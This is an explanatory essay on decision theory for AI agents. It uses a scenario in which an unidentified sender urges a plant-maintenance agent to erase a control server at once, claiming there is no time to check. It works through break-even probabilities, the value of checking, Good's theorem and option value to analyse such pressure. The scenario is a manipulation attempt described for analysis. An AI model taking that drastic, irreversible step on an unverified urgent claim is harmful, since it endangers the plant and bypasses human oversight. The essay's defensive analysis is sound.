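# Act now or check first: value of information and option value when an AI agent faces an urgent claim

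## What is an AI agent choosing between when it is told there is no time to check?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, moving money, and changing files or machines, as well as producing text. It may receive an urgent claim, which is a statement that serious harm will follow unless it acts at once. If the claim is true, delay does some harm, perhaps a great deal, but an agent that acts on a false claim does needless damage. Discovering the mistake afterwards helps little if nobody can undo the action.

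Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard way to weigh those two mistakes against each other using a probability and a few values. Doctors use the same method when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill.

### The chemical plant

Suppose an AI agent installs updates, manages accounts and watches the logs on a chemical plant's computer systems. A sender it cannot identify tells it that an intruder has got into the control network and is about to open a valve, and that only erasing the control server now will save the workers on shift. The sender adds that there is no time to check. The agent has the access rights to erase the server. Erasing it is the drastic step, meaning the damaging and irreversible action that the sender of the urgent claim wants.

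Alarms of this kind are sometimes true. On April 7, 2025, intruders took control of a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released 500 litres of water per second for four hours before anyone stopped them, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). Nobody was hurt. A more doubtful alarm came in February 2021, when an employee of the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye jump from 100 to 11,000 parts per million and changed it back, and officials announced a hack. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that two years later the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and that the former city manager attributed the change to an employee.

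At Oldsmar, the remedy was to type the old value back in, whoever had changed the setting. In the chemical plant case, erasing the server makes sense only if both claims in the message are true, that an intruder is about to open the valve and that nothing less drastic will stop him.

Security agencies advise against giving a language model decisions like this. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, covers the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Because AI systems can fabricate plausible falsehoods, it advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. It also tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The agent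 in the example has no safety role. It looks after computers, which requires permission to erase them, but the message makes using that ordinary permission a safety decision.

### The options

The message offers a choice between erasing the server and letting people die. The agent has more options than that:

- It can take the drastic step.
- It can decline, and carry on with its ordinary work.
- It can check first, for instance by reading the valve's sensors or the login records, and then decide.
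- It can take a holding action, a cheap and reversible step that slows or limits the harm while it checks, such as cutting the server off from the outside network for a few minutes.
- It can defer, which means leaving the decision to an authorised human (here, the shift supervisor) instead of taking the step on its own judgement.

An agent could do several of these together, such as cutting the connection, alerting the supervisor and reading the sensors within the same minute. Developers already ask for some of this in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists being misled by a third party as one way an assistant can go wrong, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website. The assistant should therefore work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions. This is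 sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how likely a claim must be before acting on it is better than ignoring it, which requires numbers.

### Probability, evidence and expected value

The agent does not know whether the claim is true. Its degree of belief is a probability between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly it should believe the claim, given the information it has. A probability of 5% that the valve is about to open describes the agent's evidence, since the valve either is about to open or isn't.

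New evidence should change the number, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Picture 10,000 night shifts at plants like this one (the figures are invented). On 10 of them the claim would be true, and on 5 of those 10 somebody sends a warning like the one above. On the other 9,990 shifts the claim would be false, but 95 of them bring such a warning anyway, from a hoaxer or a faulty monitoring script. That makes 100 warnings, 5 of them true. As a formula:

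P(claim true, given the message) = P(message, given that the claim is true) × P(claim true) / P(message) = 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.05

The warning has raised the probability fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%. That makes it strong evidence, but nineteen in twenty such warnings are still false. The size of the rise depends on how much more often a message like this appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Capital letters and a countdown add nothing if hoaxers use them as often as honest senders do. CISA asks plant operators to make a related comparison when they judge an AI system's own alarms, between the false positives and the base rate of true ones.

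The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that has a 1 in 10 chance of paying 50 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of 5. In orthodox decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it, an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value.

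### The values at stake

For now, we compare only two of the options: erasing the server at once and declining. Acting in time on a true claim is worth B = 100. Acting on a false claim loses C = 40. Declining is worth 0.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the server now | +100 | −40 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The table measures the value of erasing the server relative to declining in the same circumstances, so declining is zero even when the claim is true and workers are injured. B is the harm that erasing the server averts if the claim is true, minus the value of whatever the erasure destroys. C is the damage the erasure does if there was no harm to avert. The choice depends only on these differences, so setting both entries for declining to zero doesn't affect it.

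The units are arbitrary. Utilities have definite values only after somebody has stipulated a zero point and a unit, and multiplying every entry in the table by ten would not change the decision. The ratio of B to C does matter, and it is difficult to set because real harms are hard to put on one scale. The workers' lives have to be weighed against lost production, the labour of rebuilding, and some hours in which a chemical process runs without its control server, which may itself be dangerous. Choosing values of 100 and 40 requires such a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) doubts that an agent should be able to compare making two more people literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It treats such incommensurable goods as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with unbounded value, imprecise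 probabilities and aversion to risk.

These difficulties are real, but the agent still has to decide whether to erase the server, and either choice implies some view of how the harms compare. Writing the numbers down at least lets someone else dispute them.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Erasing the server at once then has the expected value

*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C

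and declining has the expected value 0. The two are equal when *p* × B = (1 − *p*) × C. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (B + C) = C, and so

*p* = C / (B + C) = 40 / 140, or about 29%.

Acting at once beats declining only when *p* is above this break-even probability. At *p* = 5%, the figure from the 10,000 shifts, acting at once is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 40 = 5 − 38 = −33. At 50% it would be worth 50 − 20 = +30.

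The threshold is well below one half because the benefit of acting on a true claim is two and a half times the harm of acting on a false one. If erasing the server and declining were the only options, an agent that waited until it thought the claim was more likely true than false would wait too long. The agent also doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*, only to know which side of 29% it is on. It may have no good reason to choose 5% over 2% or 10%, but erasing the server is worse than declining at all three (about −37 at 2%, −33 at 5% and −26 at 10%).

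The calculation is much more sensitive to the stakes. If B rises to 1,000 and C stays at 40, the break-even probability drops to 40/1,040, just under 4%. The same 5% claim is now worth acting on, with an expected value of 50 − 38 = +12. So an agent that takes its value of B from the message lets whoever wrote the message control a good part of the decision.

### How far can anyone undo it?

C also includes an unstated judgement about what happens after a mistake. Most actions fall somewhere between reversible and irreversible, though people tend to sort them into one or the other. Undoing an action takes time and resources, and may leave part of the damage in place.

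*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that must revise their work midway, sorts actions by the burden of undoing them. An action that changed nothing imposes no burden. One with an exact inverse usually imposes little, one that can only be compensated for always imposes some, and actions in the last class cannot even be compensated for. Once the agent has acted, only different tools, such as ones with a built-in way to undo their effects, can reduce this burden, and a better planner or model cannot.

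*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes for the tools that AI agents call. The examples in the right-hand column apply the paper's criteria to the plant.

| Class | What recovery takes | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the valve's sensor log |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
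| R2, compensable | A further action at a bounded, knowable cost | Ordering an inspection that the plant can cancel for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Other people, an outside process or unbounded effort | Revoking the operators' credentials |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Erasing the only copy of the plant's records |

They count a change as exactly restorable only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent (or whoever it acts for) can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An undo command does not guarantee any of this. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy wiped out a colleague's later edits in all eight cases where there were any. Assigning the classes is also uncertain. When one of the two authors, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools from their draft registry, 75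 ratings matched the draft and 67 classed the tool as less reversible than the draft had.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a score between 0 and 1. Their program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse what the agent proposes to do and gives the whole sequence the lowest score of any step, so one irreversible step makes the score zero. The scores depend on handwritten annotations, and *POLAR* notes that the recovery sequence is a hypothesis about what would work.

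*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undoing in terms of consequences as well as commands. For example, reverting a local file does not retract a software release. At the plant, a backup might restore the control server's software, but it would not undo the hours in which nobody had proper control of the process, or recover any records that existed only on that machine. Engineers would have to do the rebuilding, which already puts the erasure in class R3, and the lost records put it in R4. The figure of 40 includes all of these consequences.

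### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation that gives −33 compares erasing the server now with never erasing it, and it treats the 5% as fixed. But the agent could also check the valve's sensors or telephone the control room before deciding. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can likewise treat, withhold treatment or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, therefore worked out two thresholds instead of one. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in the range between them. The break-even probability of 29% has no such range around it because the calculation leaves out the option of learning more before choosing.

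## How much is it worth to check the claim?

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Reading the valve's sensors, for instance, is useful only if some possible result would change what the agent does.

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), developed the idea of the value of information for people deciding whether to take a statistical sample, and measured it as a rise in expected utility. The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard measured it as a buying price, the most that anyone should pay for the information. His student Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, describes perfect information as the services of a clairvoyant who knows the exact value of any uncertain quantity. The value of those services is easy to calculate, and no real check can be worth more.

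### A perfect check

Suppose the agent can ask a clairvoyant whether the urgent claim is true, and gets the answer instantly and for free. If the claim is true, which has probability *p*, the agent erases the server and gains B. If it is false, the agent declines and loses nothing. Choosing with the answer in hand is therefore worth *p* × B. Choosing without it is worth either 0 or *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C, whichever is larger. The difference is

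value of a perfect check = *p* × B − max(0, *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. With B = 100 and C = 40, a perfect check at *p* = 5% is worth 5 − 0 = 5. At *p* = 50% it is worth 50 − 30 = 20.

| Probability that the claim is true | Best choice without a check | Value of that choice | Value of choosing after a perfect check | Value of the check |
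|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Decline | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 29% (break-even) | Either | 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 50% | Erase | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 90% | Erase | 86 | 90 | 4 |
| 100% | Erase | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The check is worth most at the break-even probability, where the agent has no reason to prefer either option. Below that probability, an agent without a check would decline, so the clairvoyant helps only when the claim is true, and the formula simplifies to *p* × B. Above it, the agent would erase the server, so the clairvoyant helps only when the claim is false, and the formula simplifies to (1 − *p*) × C. The check is worth nothing at 0% and 100%, because no answer could change the agent's choice.

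Higher stakes can make a check more valuable too. If B is 1,000 and *p* is 5%, erasing the server at once has an expected value of +12. Choosing after a perfect check is worth 50, so the check adds 38. A sender who exaggerates the danger therefore doesn't make an instant, free check any less worthwhile.

The value of a perfect check is also an upper limit on the value of any real one. In the original example, that limit is 5 at *p* = 5%, so the agent can skip the sensors if reading them would lose it more than 5, through delay or anything else, however accurate they are.

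### A check that makes mistakes

A real sensor can stick, and an engineer testing the valve can look like an intruder. Suppose the sensor check confirms 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Out of 2,000 warnings like the one at the plant, 100 are true and 1,900 are false. The check confirms 90 of the true ones and 95 of the false ones. Only 90 of the 185 confirmed warnings are true, so a confirmation raises *p* from 5% to about 49%.

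The claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true. But 49% is well above 29%, so if the agent has no other way to check and must either erase the server or decline, it should erase it. If the check does not confirm the claim, *p* drops to about 0.6% and the agent should decline. The value of the check is what the agent gains by acting on the true confirmations, minus what it loses by acting on the false ones:

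0.05 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.05 × 40 = 4.5 − 1.9 = 2.6

This is about half the value of the perfect check. At *p* = 50%, the same sensors are worth 14 and the perfect check is worth 20.

When a claim is unlikely, false confirmations reduce a check's value more than missed ones do. If the sensors confirmed only 60% of true claims instead of 90%, the check would still be worth 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 at *p* = 5%. If they still confirmed 90% of true claims but also confirmed 20% of false ones, a confirmation would raise *p* only to 19%. The agent would then decline regardless of what the sensors showed, so the check would be worth nothing.

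Even the better sensors are useless when the agent is already sure enough that the claim is true or false. If *p* is below about 2%, it stays under the break-even probability even when the sensors confirm the claim. If *p* is above about 79%, it stays over the break-even probability even when they fail to confirm it. The agent should check first when *p* is between these two thresholds, which are the plant's version of the ones Pauker and Kassirer worked out for doctors. The 2% and 79% figures assume a test that costs nothing, and any cost would narrow the range between them.

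### Asking the same source twice

Suppose the sender repeats the warning a minute later. By Bayes' rule, the second message supports the claim only to the extent that it is more likely to follow the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A hoaxer can easily send another message, and a faulty monitoring script may keep sending them. If 90% of true warnings are repeated and 80% of false ones are, the second message raises *p* from 5% to 5.6%.

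Both messages came from the same sender, so if the first is false, the second is probably false for the same reason. The first message raised *p* from 0.1% to 5%. An agent could easily overlook the shared source, treat the second message as independent evidence of the same strength, raise *p* to about 73%, and erase the server.

A check through another source can add much more if its errors are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, an error by one source doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Suppose the sensors have confirmed the claim, so that *p* is 49%, and the agent telephones someone who can see the valve. If that person makes mistakes as often as the sensors do, but independently, a second confirmation raises *p* to about 94%. A denial lowers it to about 9%, well below the break-even probability.

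The telephone call is worth 14.6 at this point, over five times what the sensor check was worth when *p* was 5%, because the first confirmation left the agent much less sure what to do. Reading the same stuck sensor again would be worth nothing. Even two different instruments may not be independent if both of their readings reach the agent through the server that the intruder allegedly controls.

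A general result from Rice helps explain the difference. When the value function is quadratic, the only probabilistic factor in the value of data is how far the decision maker expects the data to shift the estimates. A repeated message should hardly shift them. At the plant, there are only two options, so a shift is worth something only if it also moves *p* across 29%.

### Good's theorem

None of the values above is negative. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free evidence cannot have negative value.

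His three-page note answered a puzzle that A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier, as Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains. Someone who wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse can work out one probability that it will win from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another from that fact together with everything else they know. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence. Everyone would rather bet using the second, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. Good's answer was that using more evidence has an expected utility at least as high. The proof goes like this:

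1. The agent has several possible acts and several hypotheses about the world. Each act has a utility under each hypothesis.
2. If the agent chooses now, it must pick one act for all the cases it might be in. It picks the act with the highest expected utility overall.
3. Now divide each act's expected utility into parts, one for each result that the check might give. The parts add up to the same total as before.
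4. If the agent checks first, it can pick the best act for each result separately.
5. For any given result, that act is at least as good as the one the agent would have picked without checking. Adding up the results, checking first is at least as good overall.

In symbols, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from cases in which the check gives result *k*. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

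The left side is the value of checking first and the right side is the value of choosing now. For the sensor check at *p* = 5%, the parts are:

| | Sensors confirm | Sensors do not confirm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the server | +2.6 | −35.6 | −33 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the check, the agent has to choose a whole row, and the better row is worth 0. If it checks first, it can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 2.6 + 0 = 2.6. The two values are equal only when the same act is best whatever the result of the check.

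Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise the nation's total income after tax. If it can choose a different tax regime for each state, it will do at least as well as with the best single regime for the whole country.

Good's result concerns expected value, so an individual check can still turn out badly. In 95 of the 2,000 cases above, the sensors confirm a false claim and the agent erases a server it would otherwise have left alone. The agent accepts those mistakes because checking also lets it catch 90 real attacks.

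Others found the argument before Good. Ramsey proved it in his note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, which was published long after his death in 1930. Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

Good's theorem is about making new observations, but Ayer had asked why people should use the evidence they already have. Good replied that existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting a record is an observation. An agent that already has the plant's login history, or earlier messages from the same sender, should therefore look at them before it acts if doing so takes almost no time or effort.

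### What the theorem assumes

The evidence has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that gathering it costs no money, takes no time and forfeits no opportunities. Someone who makes an urgent claim is saying that checking it would not be free in this sense.

The agent also has to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, which is harder than it sounds. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* describes a bettor who gives odds of 3 to 1 that the Democrats will win more than half the vote. A reliable sample of 100 voters then finds only 45 for them. Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate that, given his earlier judgements, his odds should fall to 6 to 4. But he may feel that so small a sample should barely change his odds, or he may be so convinced by it that he wants to bet 3 to 1 against the Democrats. Either reaction contradicts his earlier judgement of how much his prior evidence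 was worth, and he has to reconcile the two. An agent that doesn't know how much a sensor reading should change its beliefs has the same problem, so it can't count on the 2.6.

Finally, checking must not change the situation. Suppose searching the login records alerts a real intruder half the time, and he then opens the valve before the agent can stop him. At *p* = 50%, even a perfect check would then be worth only 25 in total, less than the 30 from erasing the server at once. At *p* = 5%, the agent should still check, because it would otherwise have declined to erase the server, and a real intruder would have opened the valve anyway.

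### Can it be rational to decline free evidence?

Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that the supposed exceptions to Good's theorem all involve a hidden downside to learning. Some clearly do. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts one such case from other philosophers. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and somebody offers to tell you who the villain is. You reasonably refuse, because knowing would spoil the novel.

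In one of Schwarz's stranger cases, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. A friend offers you a note about which box holds the money, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. If you ignore it, you can expect $1, because the money is in the box you will choose. If you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Schwarz is assuming causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. The case also depends on someone having placed the money according to a correct prediction of what you would do without evidence, and checking a valve sensor normally involves no such prediction.

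Ahmed and Salow question a different premise, that you can always tell what evidence you have received. Imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one position on either side. If it is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you think the number is probably even, but it is odd. You make the same kind of mistake wherever the hand is. If someone offered you a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1, you would turn both down without looking, but after looking you would always buy the losing one.

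One objection is that people always know what their evidence is, so you could work out the exact position from the range you had seen. Ahmed and Salow reply that the premise is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. But being unsure what you saw isn't enough to make the theorem fail. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's proof to agents who learn from uncertain evidence and update by Richard Jeffrey's rule.

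Ahmed and Salow advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do that. The agent at the plant can usually follow this advice. It can decide in advance to erase the server only if the log records a command to open the valve, since the log will either contain that entry or not.

Imprecise beliefs are a more realistic worry. The agent may be able to say only that *p* is between 2% and 10%. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to such agents under plausible theories of how they should choose. Much depends on how the agent should plan a sequence of decisions. In the plant example, every probability in the range favours declining before the sensor check. If the sensor confirms the claim, the range becomes about 27% to 67%, which includes the break-even probability, so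 the decision is no longer clear. That seems a poor reason to avoid checking, since no single probability in the original range gives this check a negative value, but the agent needs a rule for what to do next.

### Risk attitude and comparing checks

Someone in charge of several sites may want to know which of two checks is worth more, and the answer can depend on how they measure it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two measures: the rise in expected utility and the buying price, which is the most a decision-maker would pay for the information. In its example, two departments are equally averse to risk. One can take an even chance of winning or losing $1,000, or do nothing. The other can take a sure $1,000, or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Each could learn in advance how its gamble would turn out. For a range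 of moderate levels of risk aversion, the first department's information produces the larger rise in expected utility, but the second department's has the higher buying price. The two measures are certain to agree across different decisions only if utility is linear, meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

This doesn't affect whether a single agent should make a free check, because the values of 100 and 40 are already utilities. But it does mean that a risk-averse operator shouldn't rank checks at different plants by adding up utilities as if they were money. The paper recommends against using the rise in expected utility to rank them.

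A more cautious agent doesn't always have more reason to check, either. The same paper cites a 1981 result by Hilton that risk aversion and the value of information have no general relationship of this kind. Suppose the agent at the plant counts a needless erasure as a loss of 80 instead of 40. At *p* = 50%, the value of the sensor check rises from 14 to 33, because the check now prevents a worse mistake. At *p* = 5%, it falls from 2.6 to 0.7, because the agent would have declined without checking and now has more to lose by acting on a false confirmation.

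## Why does an action that cannot be undone need stronger evidence?

Checking a claim is useful only if the agent can still act on what it finds. Suppose an agent erases a server to stop someone from opening a valve, then learns that nobody was about to open it. The agent can't restore the server, which it would have kept if it had checked first. An agent that takes an irreversible action at once gives up the chance to choose after learning more.

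Economists described this cost in 1974, in work on whether to develop wild land. Others later found the same pattern in business investment.

### Developing wild land

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) studied irreversible decisions. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, presents Arrow and Fisher's argument as a choice in two periods. A landowner can develop wild land now or preserve it. Development is permanent, but if she preserves the land she can choose again in the second period. She knows what development would bring in, but not whether the preserved land will have a high or a low value. She will find out before the second choice.

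A conventional cost-benefit study would compare developing the land now with preserving it forever, using the average of the high and low values. That comparison undervalues preserving the land now, because an owner who learns that its value is low can still develop it. In a forest example from OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting and then preserving the forest is worth 320 if its value is high and 60 if it is low, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to learn the value before choosing therefore gets 320 or 140, rather than the 320 or 60 she would get by committing to preservation.

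Mäler shows that if the owner would at first preserve the land without expecting to learn anything, she will also do so when she expects to learn. In some cases, she preserves it at first only because she expects to learn. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preserving the land the quasi-option value. It is the value of being able to learn before deciding, given that the owner has postponed the irreversible step. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains that an older "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, derives from risk aversion. Quasi-option value does not, so it matters even to someone who cares only about expected value.

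Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that this quantity is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision problem, but bounded by it. He also found that some of the conclusions change when the owner can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none of it.

### Waiting to invest

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) points out that in most investments, as in developing land, the firm can't get its money back but can wait for news about prices and costs before it invests. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) treats the opportunity to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and calculates its value. In models of this kind, a firm should require a higher expected return from an investment it can't reverse than from one it can.

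Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the approach widely known with their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks one of their examples, a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now. Next period the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there forever. The interest rate is 10% per period.

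Building the factory now has an expected net value of 600, so a firm that had to decide now or never would build it. If the firm committed today to building one period later, the value would fall to 545, because it would miss the first period's sales. But if it waits to see the price and builds only if the price rises, the value is 773, so it should wait.

*Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1988) finds that, with moderate uncertainty, a firm should build much less capacity if it cannot reverse the investment than if it can.

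### The argument at the plant

The agent faces the same kind of choice. Suppose *p* is 50%, and the agent can make a perfect check that takes a few minutes. An intruder may do some of the harm in that time, so erasing the server afterwards averts only part of it. The surviving share, *s*, is the fraction of the benefit still obtainable after the check. If *s* is 0.85 and the claim is true, erasing the server after the check is worth 85 instead of 100. A needless erasure still loses 40.

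The agent can then do one of three things:

1. Erase the server at once. This is worth 30, as before.
2. Let the same few minutes pass without learning anything, and then erase the server. This is worth 0.5 × 85 − 0.5 × 40 = 22.5.
3. Make the check, and erase the server only if the claim is true. This is worth 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 0 = 42.5.

Nobody would choose the second course, but it separates two effects of waiting. Delay alone lowers the value from 30 to 22.5, a loss of 7.5. Learning after the agent has postponed the erasure raises the value from 22.5 to 42.5, and this gain of 20 is the quasi-option value. The net value of waiting is the gain minus the loss, or 20 − 7.5 = 12.5.

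So erasing the server at once is a mistake, even though its expected value of 30 makes it better than never erasing the server. The agent has a third choice worth 42.5, and erasing the server now would make that choice impossible.

An irreversible step needs stronger evidence when the agent could check first instead. If the agent can only erase the server or decline, a probability *p* of 29% is enough to justify erasing it. If it can also check first, erasing the server at once is best only when *p* is above about 73%.

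The threshold is higher only if a check could tell the agent something useful. If no check could, the agent would be choosing between 30 and 22.5, and it should erase the server at once, even though that can't be undone. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't reduce the uncertainty.

### Two option values

Economists have used similar names for the 20 and the 12.5. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of learning, assuming the decision-maker has postponed the project. Dixit and Pindyck's option value, also called the real option value, is the net value of postponing the project, assuming the decision-maker will learn. In the factory example, the quasi-option value is 227 and the real option value is 773 − 600 = 173.

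The two can be equal or very different at the plant, depending on *p*:

| Probability that the claim is true | Erase now | Postpone without learning | Postpone and learn | Quasi-option value | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −33 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 50% | 30 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 86 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 4 | −9.5 |

At 5%, the agent would decline if it had to choose immediately, so it loses nothing by waiting and the two values are the same. At 90%, learning is still worth 4, but the agent loses 13.5 by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's formula would give 0 instead of −9.5 in the last row, because an agent with the option to wait doesn't have to use it.

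The quasi-option value is never negative, so an agent that mistook it for the net gain from waiting would never find a reason to act at once. At 90%, it would wait and lose 9.5. A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that the quasi-option value of preserving land need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had made the opposite mistake by calculating the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative. They also quoted Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility does not by itself rule out an action.

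The opposite mistake is to compare the value of acting now with the quasi-option value alone. An agent that waits can still erase the server later, and Traeger calls the value of waiting without learning anything the simple option value. His rule is to act now only if the value of acting exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. At 50%, erasing the plant's server now is worth 30, while learning is worth 20 and waiting without learning is worth 22.5. The agent should check because 30 is less than 20 + 22.5, even though it is more than 20.

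An agent can also count the value of learning twice. Fisher and Hanemann describe the quasi-option value as a correction, like a tax on development, for an analysis that ignores future learning. An analysis that already includes the choice after the check doesn't need that correction. Suppose *p* is 80%. Erasing the server at once is worth 72 and checking first is worth 68, so the agent should act. If it added the quasi-option value of 8 to the 68, which already includes it, it would get 76 and wrongly decide to check first.

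The terms are still not settled. OECD first describes quasi-option value as the value of the information that delay provides, but later says it is more precisely the increase in expected value from waiting, compared with the best immediate choice. At the plant, the first definition gives 20 and the second gives 12.5. Whether a positive option value means that it is better to wait therefore depends on which definition the writer is using.

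### When the agent can undo the step

So far we have assumed that a needless erasure loses 40 and that nothing can reduce the loss afterwards. Suppose instead that the plant has a backup, so the agent can restore most of what it erased if it later learns that the claim was false. The loss from a needless erasure is then whatever it takes to restore the server, plus any damage in the meantime. The table keeps *p* at 50% and the other numbers unchanged.

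| Loss from a needless erasure | Erase at once | Check first | Net value of waiting | Probability above which erasing at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 73% |
| 30 | 35 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 67% |
| 15 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 47.5 | 42.5 | −5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50 | 42.5 | −7.5 | 0% |

As the step becomes easier to undo, the agent needs less evidence to take it. In the last row, it should act on any warning that has a chance of being true, since a mistake would lose nothing and a delay might lose something. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the equivalent point about firms, that uncertainty doesn't affect when they make an investment they can reverse. The server case never quite reaches the last row, because a backup can't undo the hours spent without the server.

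The agent may not know whether the backup works. Mäler considers a developer who is unsure whether a change will be irreversible, and shows that the best amount of development falls as irreversibility becomes more likely. It is never more than the best amount for a change that is certainly reversible, or less than the best amount for one that is certainly irreversible. At the plant, suppose a needless erasure loses 10 if the backup works and 40 if it doesn't. At *p* = 50%, erasing the server at once is better than checking only if the average loss from a needless erasure is below 15, so the agent would have to be more than 83% sure that the backup works. Finding out whether anyone has tested the backup may be as useful as finding out whether the claim is true.

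### When does the prospect of learning favour acting sooner?

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds when the choice is all or nothing, as with erasing a server, or when benefits rise in proportion to the size of the step. In many other decisions, such as how much a government cuts emissions or how many machines a firm buys, the step can vary in size and its benefits are not proportional. The prospect of learning then sometimes favours a larger first step.

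Larry Epstein gave a general condition in 1980. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, set it out for a decision with two stages. Imagine two people who face the same first choice, one of whom will receive better information before the second. Which of them should take the larger first step? The reasoning goes like this:

1. For each possible first step, work out the best expected value that the person could still obtain at the second stage. This depends on what they believe by then.
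2. Find how much that value would change if the first step were slightly larger.
3. Better information spreads out the beliefs that the person might end up with. They are more likely to become nearly certain one way or the other, although the average of those possible beliefs stays the same.
4. If the change in step 2 is a concave function of beliefs, meaning that its graph bends downwards like an arch, spreading the beliefs out lowers its average. A larger first step then looks less attractive, and the person who expects to learn more should take a smaller one.
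5. If the function is convex, so that its graph bends upwards, the person who expects to learn more should take a larger one.

If it is neither, Mäler notes, better information can move the first step either way.

In one of Epstein's examples, a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't. A plausible explanation for buying more is that a firm with too few machines couldn't take advantage of a high price, so buying them early keeps that option open.

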